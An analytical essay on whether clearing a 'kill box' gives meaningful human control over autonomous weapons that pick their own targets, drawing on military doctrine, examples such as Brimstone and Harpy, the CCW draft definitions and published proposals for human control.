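# Meaningful Human Control and the Kill Box: Is Clearing an Area Enough When a Weapon Selects Its Own Targets?

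## Background: kill boxes, self-targeting weapons and the rules of attack

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Navies have used such weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. A more disputed use is to send the weapon into an area to find and strike an object that matches a target description. Defenders of this use argue that if military procedure has kept civilians and friendly troops out of the area, a weapon that makes its own final choice cannot hit anyone it should not. The area is usually called a kill box, a term from US military doctrine, where it has a narrower meaning than in the debate about autonomous weapons.

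Suppose a commander launches a missile over a 10 km by 10 km stretch of desert. The commander's staff have cleared the area, meaning that as far as they know, it contains no civilians and none of their own troops. The missile carries a stored description of a tank. It searches for up to 20 minutes and strikes when its sensors pick up a vehicle that matches the description. Nobody on the commander's side has looked at that vehicle. We will call this the desert case.

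### What the person decides and what the weapon does

The stored description is a target profile, a set of values for things that sensors can measure, such as the shape of a radar return or the heat of an engine. The missile's computer compares the sensor readings with those values and, if they are close enough, treats the object as a target. A good profile can separate a tank from a lorry, with some rate of error. But the comparison uses only physical properties, and a heat signature does not show which army owns the tank or whether its crew is still fighting.

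Before launch, a person sets the target category (tanks), the area and the length of the search. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports a widespread working assumption that these weapons do not define their own target sets. An operator specifies certain parameters, and the weapon searches its zone for vehicles that fit them. The particular vehicle to be attacked is not fixed in advance. Official definitions say that the weapon "selects" the target, but it is unclear whether selection means only finding the particular vehicle or also includes the person's earlier choice of category.

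Activating the weapon is the last thing a human does. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) explains that the environment then triggers the weapon, so the user does not know which object it will strike, or when, or exactly where. An anti-tank gunner decides to fire at a vehicle they can see, whereas the commander in the desert case decides to attack whatever turns up and matches the target profile.

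That ignorance has limits, since any strike should fall within 100 square kilometres and 20 minutes, and on something that resembles a tank to the missile's sensors. In a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, Boulanin and colleagues count such limits on place, time and target as one kind of human control. They also count measures that shape the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out while the weapon operates, and measures that let a person supervise the weapon and step in. They conclude that users need a combination of all three. The desert case relies on the limits and the emptied area, without supervision.

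Weapons that fire without human approval of each shot have existed for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. It searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, without operator input during the engagement. Sari points out that forces have so far used such systems mainly against things that are military by their nature, such as missiles and military aircraft, and in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to widen both the range of targets and the range of places. The desert case widens only the second, because a tank is as military as a missile, but civilians are more likely to cross a desert than the few kilometres of air in front of a warship.

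### The kill box in military doctrine

According to *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022), the military kill box began in the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany drew up a map grid to quickly coordinate attacks by bombers, fighters, helicopters and artillery. In the 1991 Gulf War, air forces used kill boxes against Iraqi ground forces and mobile targets far beyond the front. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) gives the size of a box as about 30 nautical miles (55 km) long and slightly less wide. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners divided each box into nine "keypads" of 10 by 10 nautical miles. The desert case's whole search area would fill less than a third of one keypad.

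By then every square on the grid was a kill box, even if no one planned to attack anything in it, and a controller could send an aircraft to one to refuel. The services changed this in 2005 with a joint manual that, according to Neuenswander and colleagues, made the kill box a fire support coordination measure, one of the lines and areas that commanders mark on a map to govern who may fire where. Since then aircraft are supposed to go to a kill box only to attack. A "blue" box allows attacks from the air, while a "purple" box allows both aircraft and artillery to strike, usually with an altitude limit that keeps the aircraft clear of the shells.

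The current edition of that manual, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), which the Army numbers ATP 3-09.34, is not public, but the definition is available in *Counterland Operations* (2020), the US Air Force's doctrine on attacking land forces from the air. It defines a kill box as a three-dimensional measure, normally combining one measure for the ground with one for the airspace above it. Within it, forces may attack surface targets without further coordination with the commander who set it up. They also don't need terminal attack control, in which a controller near the fighting clears each aircraft to release its weapons. Friendly ground units and aircraft with no part in the operation stay out. Commanders settle the coordination beforehand so that crews can strike quickly and with less risk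 of hitting their own side.

All of this concerns friendly forces. The definition does not require anyone to establish that the box is free of civilians. An "open" box is one for which coordination is complete, and it may still contain a village. A separate requirement covers civilians. Attacks in a kill box should comply with the rules of engagement and the law of war, and the designation of a box "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". The kill box of the autonomous weapons debate therefore has to meet a stricter condition than the military one, because it must be empty of everyone the weapon must not hit. Meeting that condition takes work that falls to others under the doctrinal measure.

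Even the narrower task is difficult. Commanders announce a kill box through the airspace control order, which tells all units how the airspace is in use. Fillman and DeFore found that the planning software behind the order used a data format that predated the 2005 manual and had no entry for "kill box", so staffs had relied on local workarounds. The systems in the field could not support parts of the manual's 2014 and 2018 editions. A 2021 test produced a working format but also confirmed that staffs at every level still have to track the status of each box by hand. A friendly unit that has missed the latest update may not know that the box exists.

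Forces set up kill boxes for air interdiction, which means attacking enemy forces far enough from friendly troops that detailed coordination is unnecessary. The US Air Force has crews follow the rules of engagement and identification standards in the guidance for that theatre of war. What a pilot must know about a vehicle before attacking it in an open box may therefore differ considerably between wars, even if the boxes have the same shape. According to Defense One's *When the Enemy Is Everywhere* (2016), crews in the early stages of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had to positively identify an enemy target before attacking. The article also attributes the success of kill boxes in the invasion of Iraq to an opponent who was easy to recognise, a team "wearing a jersey".

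Leaving the choice of the individual target until late is also an old practice. A ground commander can ask for an attack on a particular enemy unit or on any enemy forces in a certain area, perhaps with an order of priority such as artillery first and armour second. The second kind of request fixes a category and a place, much as the commander does in the desert case, and the aircrew find the vehicles. The crew may have the authority to release weapons, but they must meet whatever identification standard applies. In the desert case, the missile does the searching instead, and no crew looks at the target before the attack.

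### Positive and procedural identification

Positive identification means establishing what an object is by observing its characteristics before attacking it. According to Sari, NATO targeting doctrine requires the people who carry out an attack on an approved target to positively identify it just before they engage. They must determine, by eye, electronic sensors or other available means, that the person or object is the one approved. Procedural identification means inferring what an object is from where it is, when it is there and how it moves.

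Air defence crews identify aircraft both by observing them and by checking them against a plan. If a battery's radar shows an aircraft 60 km away, the crew can observe it by sending a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, analysing the signals from the aircraft's radar, or asking a fighter pilot to fly up and look at it. The crew can also consult the plan, which assigns friendly aircraft a corridor, with set altitudes and times, so that their own side does not shoot at them. An aircraft that keeps to the corridor counts as friendly, and one that comes fast from the direction of the enemy, outside every corridor, looks hostile. This inference is quick and works at ranges where nobody can see the aircraft. It fails when someone departs from the plan for an innocent reason, as the crew of a damaged bomber might by taking the shortest route home.

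The missile in the desert case combines positive and procedural identification. When its sensors match a vehicle to the profile, they make a kind of positive identification, although a machine performs it, and this establishes that the vehicle looks like a tank. The conclusion that the tank belongs to the enemy is a procedural inference, based on its presence in the box, where no friendly tank should be. A friendly tank that had taken a wrong turn into the area could match the profile just as well. The commander's staff must therefore establish before launch whatever the sensors cannot measure, and it must remain true for as long as the missile is searching.

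### The three rules of attack

Anyone who attacks must meet three main requirements under the law of armed conflict. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets them out, and their core also binds states outside the treaty as customary law.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The law also protects soldiers who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture.

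The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The test is what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so an unforeseeable death does not by itself make an attack disproportionate.

*Precautions.* Those who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible care to spare civilians, for instance in choosing the weapon and timing, and must call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military. They must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can fully meet that duty before anyone knows which vehicle the weapon will strike.

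Clearing the area helps with all three, so the argument from procedure is a serious one. With no civilians in the desert, the missile cannot hit one by mistake, and there is no civilian harm to weigh against the value of destroying the tank. The clearing is also itself a precaution, arguably a more effective one than a hurried glance at a blurred image, since a pilot at altitude can also mistake a tractor for a tank.

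The central question is whether it is acceptable that nobody looks at the particular vehicle a missile attacks, if procedure has cleared the area of everyone the missile must not hit.

Much depends on whether the area really is clear of civilians and friendly troops. A made-up example can stipulate that the desert is empty, but a real commander has to infer it from drone footage, patrol reports and images that may be hours old, and then hope it stays true for another 20 minutes. Even a successful clearance leaves enemy tank crews in the box. If a crew has climbed out and is standing beside the tank with their hands up, the law protects them, but the tank still matches the weapon's target profile.

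## Who selects the target when a person draws the area and the weapon finds the vehicle

In the desert case, the commander chooses the target category, tanks, but not the individual tank that the missile strikes. That depends on where the vehicles happen to be and on the search path.

Choosing a category differs from choosing an individual target in what counts as a mistake. Suppose two enemy tanks are in the box and the missile destroys the eastern one. That would be a miss for a gunner who had aimed at the western tank, but it is a success for the commander, whose order did not specify either tank. The missile can still make a mistake by hitting a lorry, but not by hitting one enemy tank instead of the other. If one tank leaves the box during the search and another drives in, the possible targets change without any new decision by the commander.

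A defender of the weapon could argue that nobody needs to choose the individual target, because the commander wants every tank in the box destroyed and it makes no difference which one the missile finds. That may be right, but a defender who argues this accepts that no person chose the individual target.

### Brimstone, from any tank to a chosen one

Britain has had a missile of roughly this kind, Brimstone, since 2005. It weighs 50 kg, flies faster than sound and destroys armoured vehicles. The RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* traces the design to the Cold War need for a "fire and forget" weapon against armoured formations, which a crew could launch before turning away. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes two modes for the original version. In direct mode, the pilot designated a particular target with the aircraft's targeting system before launch. In indirect mode, used for vehicles out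 of the crew's sight, the missile searched a pre-programmed area, which CSIS calls a "kill box", and struck the targets it recognised there.

*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), written by the weapons leader of an RAF squadron, lists the data for a launch: the target position (latitude, longitude and altitude), the distances at which the search starts and stops, the distance at which the missile destroys itself, and an attack mode. The position can be approximate, and in Mulholland's diagram the vehicle stands some way from the aimpoint. The missile flies towards that point and begins to scan at the start distance. Its radar sweeps the ground from side to side while the missile's own movement carries the sweep forward. If the radar picks up an acceptable vehicle, the missile tracks and hits it. If the missile reaches the stop distance without finding one,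 it flies on and destroys itself at the set distance.

The attack mode determines how several missiles divide the vehicles among themselves. In a column attack, the crew fires three or six missiles, and each attacks a vehicle at a different place in the line. In an area attack, three to twelve missiles search different patches of ground, which they calculate from the target position and the order of release. An instruction to hit the third vehicle in the column comes close to choosing a specific vehicle, but the missile attacks whichever vehicle is third when it arrives.

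The launch data do not specify the type of vehicle, because the missile already carries a target profile and accepts any vehicle whose radar signature matches it. Engineers usually set the values in this profile while developing the weapon, according to *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors*, a 2005 paper by Britton, Manchanda and Salmond from the British defence company QinetiQ. Mulholland lists Brimstone's targets as tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air-defence vehicles. A commander therefore chooses the category of target largely by choosing the missile, and relies on decisions engineers made years earlier about which radar signatures identify a tank.

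In trials in 2005, the RAF fired 22 Brimstones at stationary and moving targets, and 21 hit. This is good evidence that the missile can find armoured vehicles on a test range, but it does not show how often the missile would accept a bus as a target.

As Brimstone entered service, Britton and colleagues expected rules of engagement to change what commanders asked of such missiles, from "engage a valid target" to "engage the nominated target". A nominated target is the particular tank somebody has chosen, rather than any tank in the category. A target profile is not enough to find it, because two tanks of the same model look nearly identical on radar. Britton and colleagues proposed identifying the tank by the objects around it. A surveillance radar would map the position and size of each object, with the margin of error. The missile would receive this map, make its own on arrival and calculate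 which object was most probably the nominated target. If the vehicles were moving, it would need a fresh map during the flight. A missile therefore needs much more information to attack the tank a person has chosen than to attack any tank.

The RAF took a simpler route. In 2007, according to CSIS, it issued an urgent requirement to add a laser seeker, so that a person could hold a laser beam on the chosen object and the missile would home in on the reflection. British forces in Afghanistan were fighting among civilians and close to their own troops, and aircrew needed to single out one pick-up truck or one firing position. The enemy had hardly any armour, so a missile that searched for tanks was of little use. The laser also works on stationary objects that reflect little radar. The new version entered service in December 2008. The RAF first fired a Brimstone in combat six months later, in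 Afghanistan, more than four years after accepting the original missile.

The missile can still search for targets autonomously as well as follow a laser. The manufacturer's datasheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023), lists three modes: laser guidance, combined laser and radar guidance for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and fire-and-forget attack on several targets at once. Whether a person picks the individual target can therefore depend on how the crew uses the missile.

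### What the weapon recognises

Two Israeli weapons show how much the meaning of a match can vary. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its users launch it towards enemy air defences without needing to know where any radar is. It can search for two and a half hours. When it picks up a radar signal, it compares the signal with a library of known air-defence radars and dives on the source if there is a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

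Sari points out that the Harpy confirms its target by the feature that defines the category, because it looks for active air-defence radars and these transmit. This leaves little room for interpretation between the category people choose and the weapon's match. The signal also shows that the radar is working, whereas a return that looks like a tank could come from a burnt-out wreck. However, Sari describes the signal as hostile, and a sensor cannot measure hostility. The library distinguishes between models of radar, so if both sides in a war have bought the same model, the signal does not show which army is using it. The user must then infer ownership from location, as in the desert case.

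The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera and image-recognition software. In standard use, the crew chooses a target type and assigns a particular target to each bomb before release. The manufacturer leaves users to set the rules on whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack another object. It has also mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible addition. For analysis, Sari assumes a more autonomous version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose locations are unknown. This version ranks the targets it finds, divides the attack among them and tracks each chosen target until it strikes.

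Such a weapon recognises a gun by visual patterns that its software has learned from examples. These patterns are proxies for what makes the object a lawful target. If most of the example pictures showed guns under camouflage nets, the software might treat the net as part of what a gun looks like and could mistake a tractor under a net for a gun. Engineers can find such errors only by testing the weapon on enough objects that look like guns but are not. Sari also worries about systems that keep learning. If the software adjusts its own target profiles, or how certain a match must be, it becomes hard to tell whether it is applying the category that people chose or changing it.

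In this respect the desert missile is closer to Sari's version of the SPICE-250 than to the Harpy. A hot engine and a large metal hull usually indicate a tank, but other vehicles have them too. A better profile would make the missile less likely to mistake those vehicles for tanks, but the commander would still have no part in choosing between two real tanks. Similarly, the Harpy matches its targets more reliably, but its user does not choose between two radars.

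### Selection as a chain of filters

It is tempting to say that the machine selects the target and leave it there. Sari argues that this treats selection as a single act, when armed forces carry it out in many steps. In NATO's targeting cycle, the process by which the alliance decides what to attack, each step removes candidates:

- The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, approves the kinds of target that staff may consider.
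- Intelligence staff look for objects of those kinds and build a file on each.
- Other staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and recent.
- A formal review, called validation, settles whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow the attack.
- Staff rank the remaining targets, and the commander approves a list.
- Just before the strike, the crew positively identify the object in front of them as the one on the list.

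For targets that turn up at short notice, people apply the same tests faster and with less paperwork, often within one small team.

Some of these steps produce information about an object, and others use it to decide whether the object remains under consideration as a target. Sari calls the two activities identification and selection in the narrow sense. People and machines can share both. At one extreme, a weapon would run the whole cycle by itself, which Sari considers unrealistic at present because a missile cannot carry the computing power and intelligence of a headquarters. At the other, staff have already approved one vehicle at a known place, and the missile selects nothing, even if it uses a sensor to improve its aim. The Harpy and the desert missile fall between these extremes.

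In the desert case, people decide that destroying enemy armour is worthwhile, and lawyers confirm that tanks are military objectives. Engineers build the target profile and set how close a match must be. The commander's staff choose the area and clear it. After activation, the missile detects vehicles, discards those that do not match and, if several do, selects one. There is no file on that particular vehicle. In the ordinary targeting cycle, people would have checked the intelligence about it and approved the attack. Here, as Sari observes of such weapons generally, a positive match counts as both validation and approval.

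Sari's account supports part of what defenders say, because people do much of the selecting and make the decisions that require judgement about strategy and law. But people approve only a description, and the missile performs the first test of the actual vehicle. Sari concludes that a legal duty to verify the target remains unmet after activation. Sari advises that official definitions focus less on verbs such as "identify" and "select" and more on which tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the weapon.

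### The definitions applied to the desert

Governments still need to define which weapons are autonomous, because they place extra requirements on those weapons. The US Department of Defense does so in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, last revised in 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

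The directive also counts certain fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous. Their users must rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to make it likely that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The desert missile's users rely on procedure too, but for a different purpose. If a crew chooses a tank on a road and times the launch so that nothing else will be in view, a person has selected the target, and the procedure keeps the missile from confusing that tank with another object. In the desert, the staff use procedure to clear away the people and vehicles that the missile must not hit. However thoroughly they do this, they have not selected a tank. The desert missile is therefore autonomous under the directive unless "all the tanks in this box" counts as a specific target group.

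The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), has also worked on a similar phrase. Since 2024 the group's chair has circulated and revised a rolling text of draft elements for an international instrument. Paragraph 1 of the June 2026 version describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its human operator. Paragraph 1A adds that a system still counts as autonomous if a human has determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", but not if the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets".

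Sari's drafting history explains both parts of the definition. The chair included the point about sets and characteristics in December 2025 to prevent the argument that a weapon with a human-written target profile was not autonomous. Some governments then objected that the definition would cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles that forces already use lawfully. The exclusion followed in March 2026. It originally mentioned only "specific target(s)", and the June version added the group.

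That addition makes it hard to tell whether the definition covers the missile in the desert case. The commander has determined a set of potential targets by their characteristics, which keeps the missile within the definition. But "every tank in this box" also sounds like a group, and if people have determined the group, the definition excludes the missile.

### Is "every tank in this box" a specific group?

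Governments argued about the exclusion on 1 September 2026, after paragraphs 1 and 1A had become paragraph 25 of the group's draft final report. An automatic transcript of the debate is available as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Norway's delegate took the exclusion to cover one highly individual target, such as an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate, or one highly individual group, such as "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". Nobody has singled out each tank in the convoy, but the tanks share an identity because they are together at one place and time. The delegate said that merely being an enemy vehicle does not make something part of a specific group.

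On 4 September, a few hours before the group was due to adopt its final report, the chair put a similar understanding on record. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". But a weapon that works out which objects within a category to engage remains within the definition. No delegation disputed this at the meeting, and the group adopted its report by consensus that day, as the chair later confirmed (United Nations, 2026). A chair's statement carries less weight than the agreed text, but it is the clearest answer available. On this reading, "every tank in this box" is a category with a boundary around it, so the desert missile is an autonomous weapon system.

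There is also a good reason to prefer this answer regardless of what the chair said. Every weapon of this kind has a search area and a target profile. If the two together were enough to make a specific group, "every air-defence radar in this loitering area" would be one, and the definition would exclude the Harpy as well. This would be true whether the box covered 100 square kilometres or 10,000. The definition would then include hardly any weapon that a commander would want to use.

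The answer affects which rules apply, because the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the definition in paragraph 25 "the foundation for all subsequent provisions". If the tanks in the box counted as a specific group, the report's provisions on human judgement and control would not cover the desert missile, and the US directive would not require the additional review for autonomous weapons. The ordinary law of war would still apply, but a force could avoid these special rules by marking out an area on a map.

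If the tanks are not a specific group, the missile is an autonomous weapon system. Neither document prohibits it for that reason alone, but its users have more conditions to meet. The same is presumably true for users of a Brimstone that searches an area for any armoured vehicle, even though that missile has been in service since 2005. This kind of result worried some governments. Defenders of the desert missile can also no longer say that a person selected the target, and have to show that choosing the category and the area is enough control.

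Whether the missile meets the definition, as the chair understands it, can depend solely on what the staff know about the vehicles in the box, and that knowledge goes out of date. Suppose a drone operator watches six tanks drive into the box, and the commander launches the missile to destroy one of them. The staff have now identified a particular formation, so the missile is outside the definition for this attack, even though the missile, the profile and the box are the same as in the original example. But if a seventh tank has driven in from the other side, the missile may strike that one.

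Several governments saw the problem. Norway, taking up a point from Brazil, wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. An earlier version of this idea referred to the moment of engagement, and Israel's delegate replied to it that the essential question was who determines the target. Singapore's delegate doubted that anyone could determine the circumstances of an attack, since the weather may change and the enemy may move, and suggested that people should take the anticipated circumstances into account. Singapore's wording is more realistic, but it would let staff rely on a poor forecast. Israel's test is simpler, but on its own it could be met by a commander who lost sight of the six tanks an hour before launch, because that commander has determined a group of targets even though the missile will search for any tank it can find.

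The condition in the US directive is more useful here because it connects the person's choice with what the seeker will detect. The strength of that connection depends mainly on time and area. Suppose a drone operator reports a column of tanks and a crew immediately fires a Brimstone at it from 20 km away. The missile is supersonic and arrives in about a minute, while a tank travelling at 40 km/h covers less than 700 metres in that time. The vehicles its radar finds are very probably the ones in the report. In the desert case, the search can last 20 minutes, and a tank moving at the same speed can cross the whole box in 15.

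## How meaningful human control has been defined

If nobody selects the particular tank in the desert case, the missile's defenders need a standard of control that a commander can meet without selecting it. Since 2013, most proposals for such a standard have used the phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by the British campaign group Article 36. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I on the legal review of new weapons.

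### Control over individual attacks

A British minister had promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and had written that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step". The ministry wrote that this would be legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war. It thought some autonomy was "probably achievable now" where targets are easy to distinguish and there is little clutter, and it cited data from Brimstone.

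This is close to the desert case. Article 36 objected that the ministry gave no guidance on how narrowly to define the target or the setting so that a person would still control the attack. It asked the government to commit itself to meaningful human control "over individual attacks", with at least three requirements:

- *Information.* The operator and the planners need adequate information on the context of the target area, on why any specific object has been suggested as a target, on the aims of the mission, and on the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon.
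- *Action.* A person must start the attack by a positive action.
- *Accountability.* The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Article 36 also rejected the simplest defence of the desert missile, that the commander has set its parameters by choosing a target profile and drawing a line on a map. Someone sets parameters for every autonomous weapon, it wrote, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". The desert commander has more than parameters, because clearing the area also produces information about the context. The requirement to know why a specific object has been suggested as a target is harder to meet, since the missile finds its vehicle after launch without reporting which one it has chosen. If it were enough to know in advance that the missile will attack a vehicle because it matches the profile, the requirement would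 exclude nothing, since every user of such a weapon knows that.

In *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Article 36 set out four elements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, meaning that its users can understand how it works. The user must have accurate information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. There must be timely human judgement and action, with "a potential for timely intervention". There must also be accountability "to a certain standard".

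This list does not include the requirement about specific objects. Article 36 relied more on an argument about area and time. In equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer search means less control, because the user knows less about what is there and more can change. People may enter or leave, or the commander's aims may change after launch.

The 2016 paper also explains why the group attached control to attacks. Additional Protocol I places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must be people because a machine cannot have legal duties. Article 36 inferred that a person must make a legal judgement about each attack. However, one attack may involve several strikes on several objects, and the law sets no limit on how far apart in space or time those strikes may be. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the concept of an attack, and the word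 "meaningful" was supposed to prevent this. If a week-long search of a whole province counted as one attack, for example, a single judgement at the start would cover every strike that followed.

In an example that resembles the desert case, Article 36 considered a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles in a group of fighting vehicles. It wrote that this might be reasonable if the vehicles were known to be in a "reasonably bounded geographical area" that the commander knew about. As the area widens, the commander understands less of it, and at some point a legal assessment becomes unreasonable. Article 36 did not say where that point lies. A hundred square kilometres of flat, empty desert under constant watch might still be small enough. But the example starts with a group of vehicles that somebody has located, whereas the desert commander may not know whether the box contains any tanks.

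### What existing weapons suggest

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that forces already use without controversy. They thought a standard soldiers had hardly ever met could not explain what was new about autonomy. Their main example of such a standard was a 2014 proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaign group. ICRAC wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre answered that people have fought without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody could ever recall a stone from a sling.

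They did not accept just any human involvement, though. Suppose a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires the weapon but has no meaningful control over it. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers. But the pilot combines their information with knowledge of the weapon and the situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful. From comparisons like this Horowitz and Scharre derived three components:

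1. Human operators make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons".
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to be sure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. The design and testing of the weapon, and the training of its operators, ensure effective control over its use.

The desert commander makes a conscious decision and, if the missile is well tested and its users well trained, has effective control in this sense. Horowitz and Scharre expressly allow fire-and-forget weapons that nobody can recall. The commander has enough information if the law requires knowing only the category of target and the state of the area, but not if it requires someone to check the particular vehicle. The definition therefore cannot settle the desert case until that legal question is resolved.

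The weapons that Horowitz and Scharre examined do not settle the question either. The pilot in their example shoots at a particular aircraft. At least 30 countries have automatic defensive guns and missiles, whose crews do not choose each target but watch the system and can switch it off. The desert commander, by contrast, does not choose the vehicle or watch the missile.

Horowitz and Scharre also found two views of what the concept is for. Some people see meaningful human control as a way to ensure that forces obey existing law, while others see it as an additional requirement that a weapon could fail even if its use broke no other rule. Horowitz and Scharre did not settle this question, or whether control must apply to each attack, to the rules of engagement above it or to the design of the weapon.

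### The wider loop and the tactical level

Two Dutch government advisory bodies, one on international affairs (AIV) and one on international law (CAVV), answered that last question in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). They adopted Horowitz and Scharre's three components but disagreed with Article 36 about where to look for control. They distinguished a narrow loop, in which a particular target is selected and engaged, from a wider loop that covers the entire targeting process, from setting objectives to deciding whether to deploy the weapon at all. A Harpy performs the narrow loop without a human.

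On this account, the commander in the desert case is outside the narrow loop but inside the wider one. Because nobody can stop the weapon once it is active, the decisive choice to use force is made earlier, at deployment and activation. The commander therefore has to know more than the user of an ordinary weapon. The councils wanted commanders to know how likely the sensors are to misread a signal, whether the software leaves room for false targets, under what conditions the weapon's behaviour becomes uncertain, and whether civilians are in the area. They considered uncertainty about the weapon's actions "less problematic" where there are only military targets.

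The councils reported that Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had some sympathy for this argument from procedure, although he opposed weapons without meaningful human control even if they would save lives. Heyns discussed the argument that a person who programs a weapon for a clearly defined area and a limited time has already assessed military necessity and proportionality, and has thereby exercised a form of control. He thought this could be a useful interpretation of meaningful human control.

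The wider loop is a weak test because almost every weapon falls within it, even a landmine, since a person decides to deploy it. Only a weapon that set its own objectives and chose when and where to deploy itself would fall outside, and the councils doubted that any state would want one. Any restraint their definition imposes comes from the knowledge they require of the commander.

The Dutch government also considered people part of the wider loop because they program the target's features and decide on deployment. The GroenLinks party objected in parliament that the government should insist on at least a human "on the loop", who can watch the weapon and intervene. The desert missile would not meet this requirement. In 2015, AIV/CAVV saw no need for new legislation on meaningful human control. By 2021, they still considered such control essential, but urged the Netherlands to support a ban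 on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of semi-autonomous ones.

Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of war, and Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, took a stricter view of who must decide. Their 2016 paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, described three layers of control. Before a conflict, people exercise control through design, development, purchasing and training. During the fighting, a commander weighs what a particular weapon is likely to do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted results. Afterwards, a system of accountability identifies who was responsible.

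All three layers matter, but good design and later investigation do not make up for missing control during an attack. Roff and Moyes placed this control at the tactical level, the lowest at which the law requires human judgement. In their view, an order from a higher headquarters is not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a person's order. The Dutch councils instead count decisions at every stage of targeting as part of human control.

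Who draws the box therefore matters. A battalion commander who launches the missile into an area that the battalion's own drones have been watching is making a tactical decision about one attack. A theatre headquarters might instead open thirty boxes at dawn and leave weapons to search them for targets all day. Roff and Moyes would not accept the headquarters' order as control over each attack, even if its staff had cleared every box with equal care.

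The desert missile can strike only once, so it cannot begin a second attack. A weapon that could destroy four tanks in the same 20 minutes would be harder to judge, because it might be carrying out one attack with four strikes, or four attacks of which a person ordered only the first. Roff and Moyes conceded that nobody has defined the limits of an attack in practical terms. They saw a particular problem with weapons that could strike widely scattered objects of the same class, because a commander would struggle to know the surroundings of each one.

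### Control across the targeting process

The pilot of a modern bomber may have little control in Article 36's sense. Merel Ekelhof's *Autonomous Weapons* (2018), written for the ICRC's law and policy blog, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians and a recommendation on which bombs to use. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses a switch. Satellite signals then guide the bombs. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal analysis.

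Ekelhof, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, concluded that it may be better to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the important decisions than whether an individual pilot has meaningful control. Analysts, lawyers and commanders have divided the work among themselves. She called control by the whole organisation "distributed control".

The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not see the target, but it supports the case for the desert missile less than it might seem to. The people behind the F-16 strike had examined the compound that the bombs hit, and someone with authority had approved it. In the desert case, nobody in the organisation has examined the tank, and distributing control among many people does not supply that missing check.

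CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, reached a similar position from battlefield evidence. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, although people made the decision to fire. From 2009 the international force there moved some of the work of protecting civilians to earlier stages of targeting. Planners gave more weight to the risks to civilians, and units watched an area to learn what normal daily life looked like before they acted. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. CNA inferred that human control works best when forces spread it across the whole targeting process instead of concentrating it on the decision to fire.

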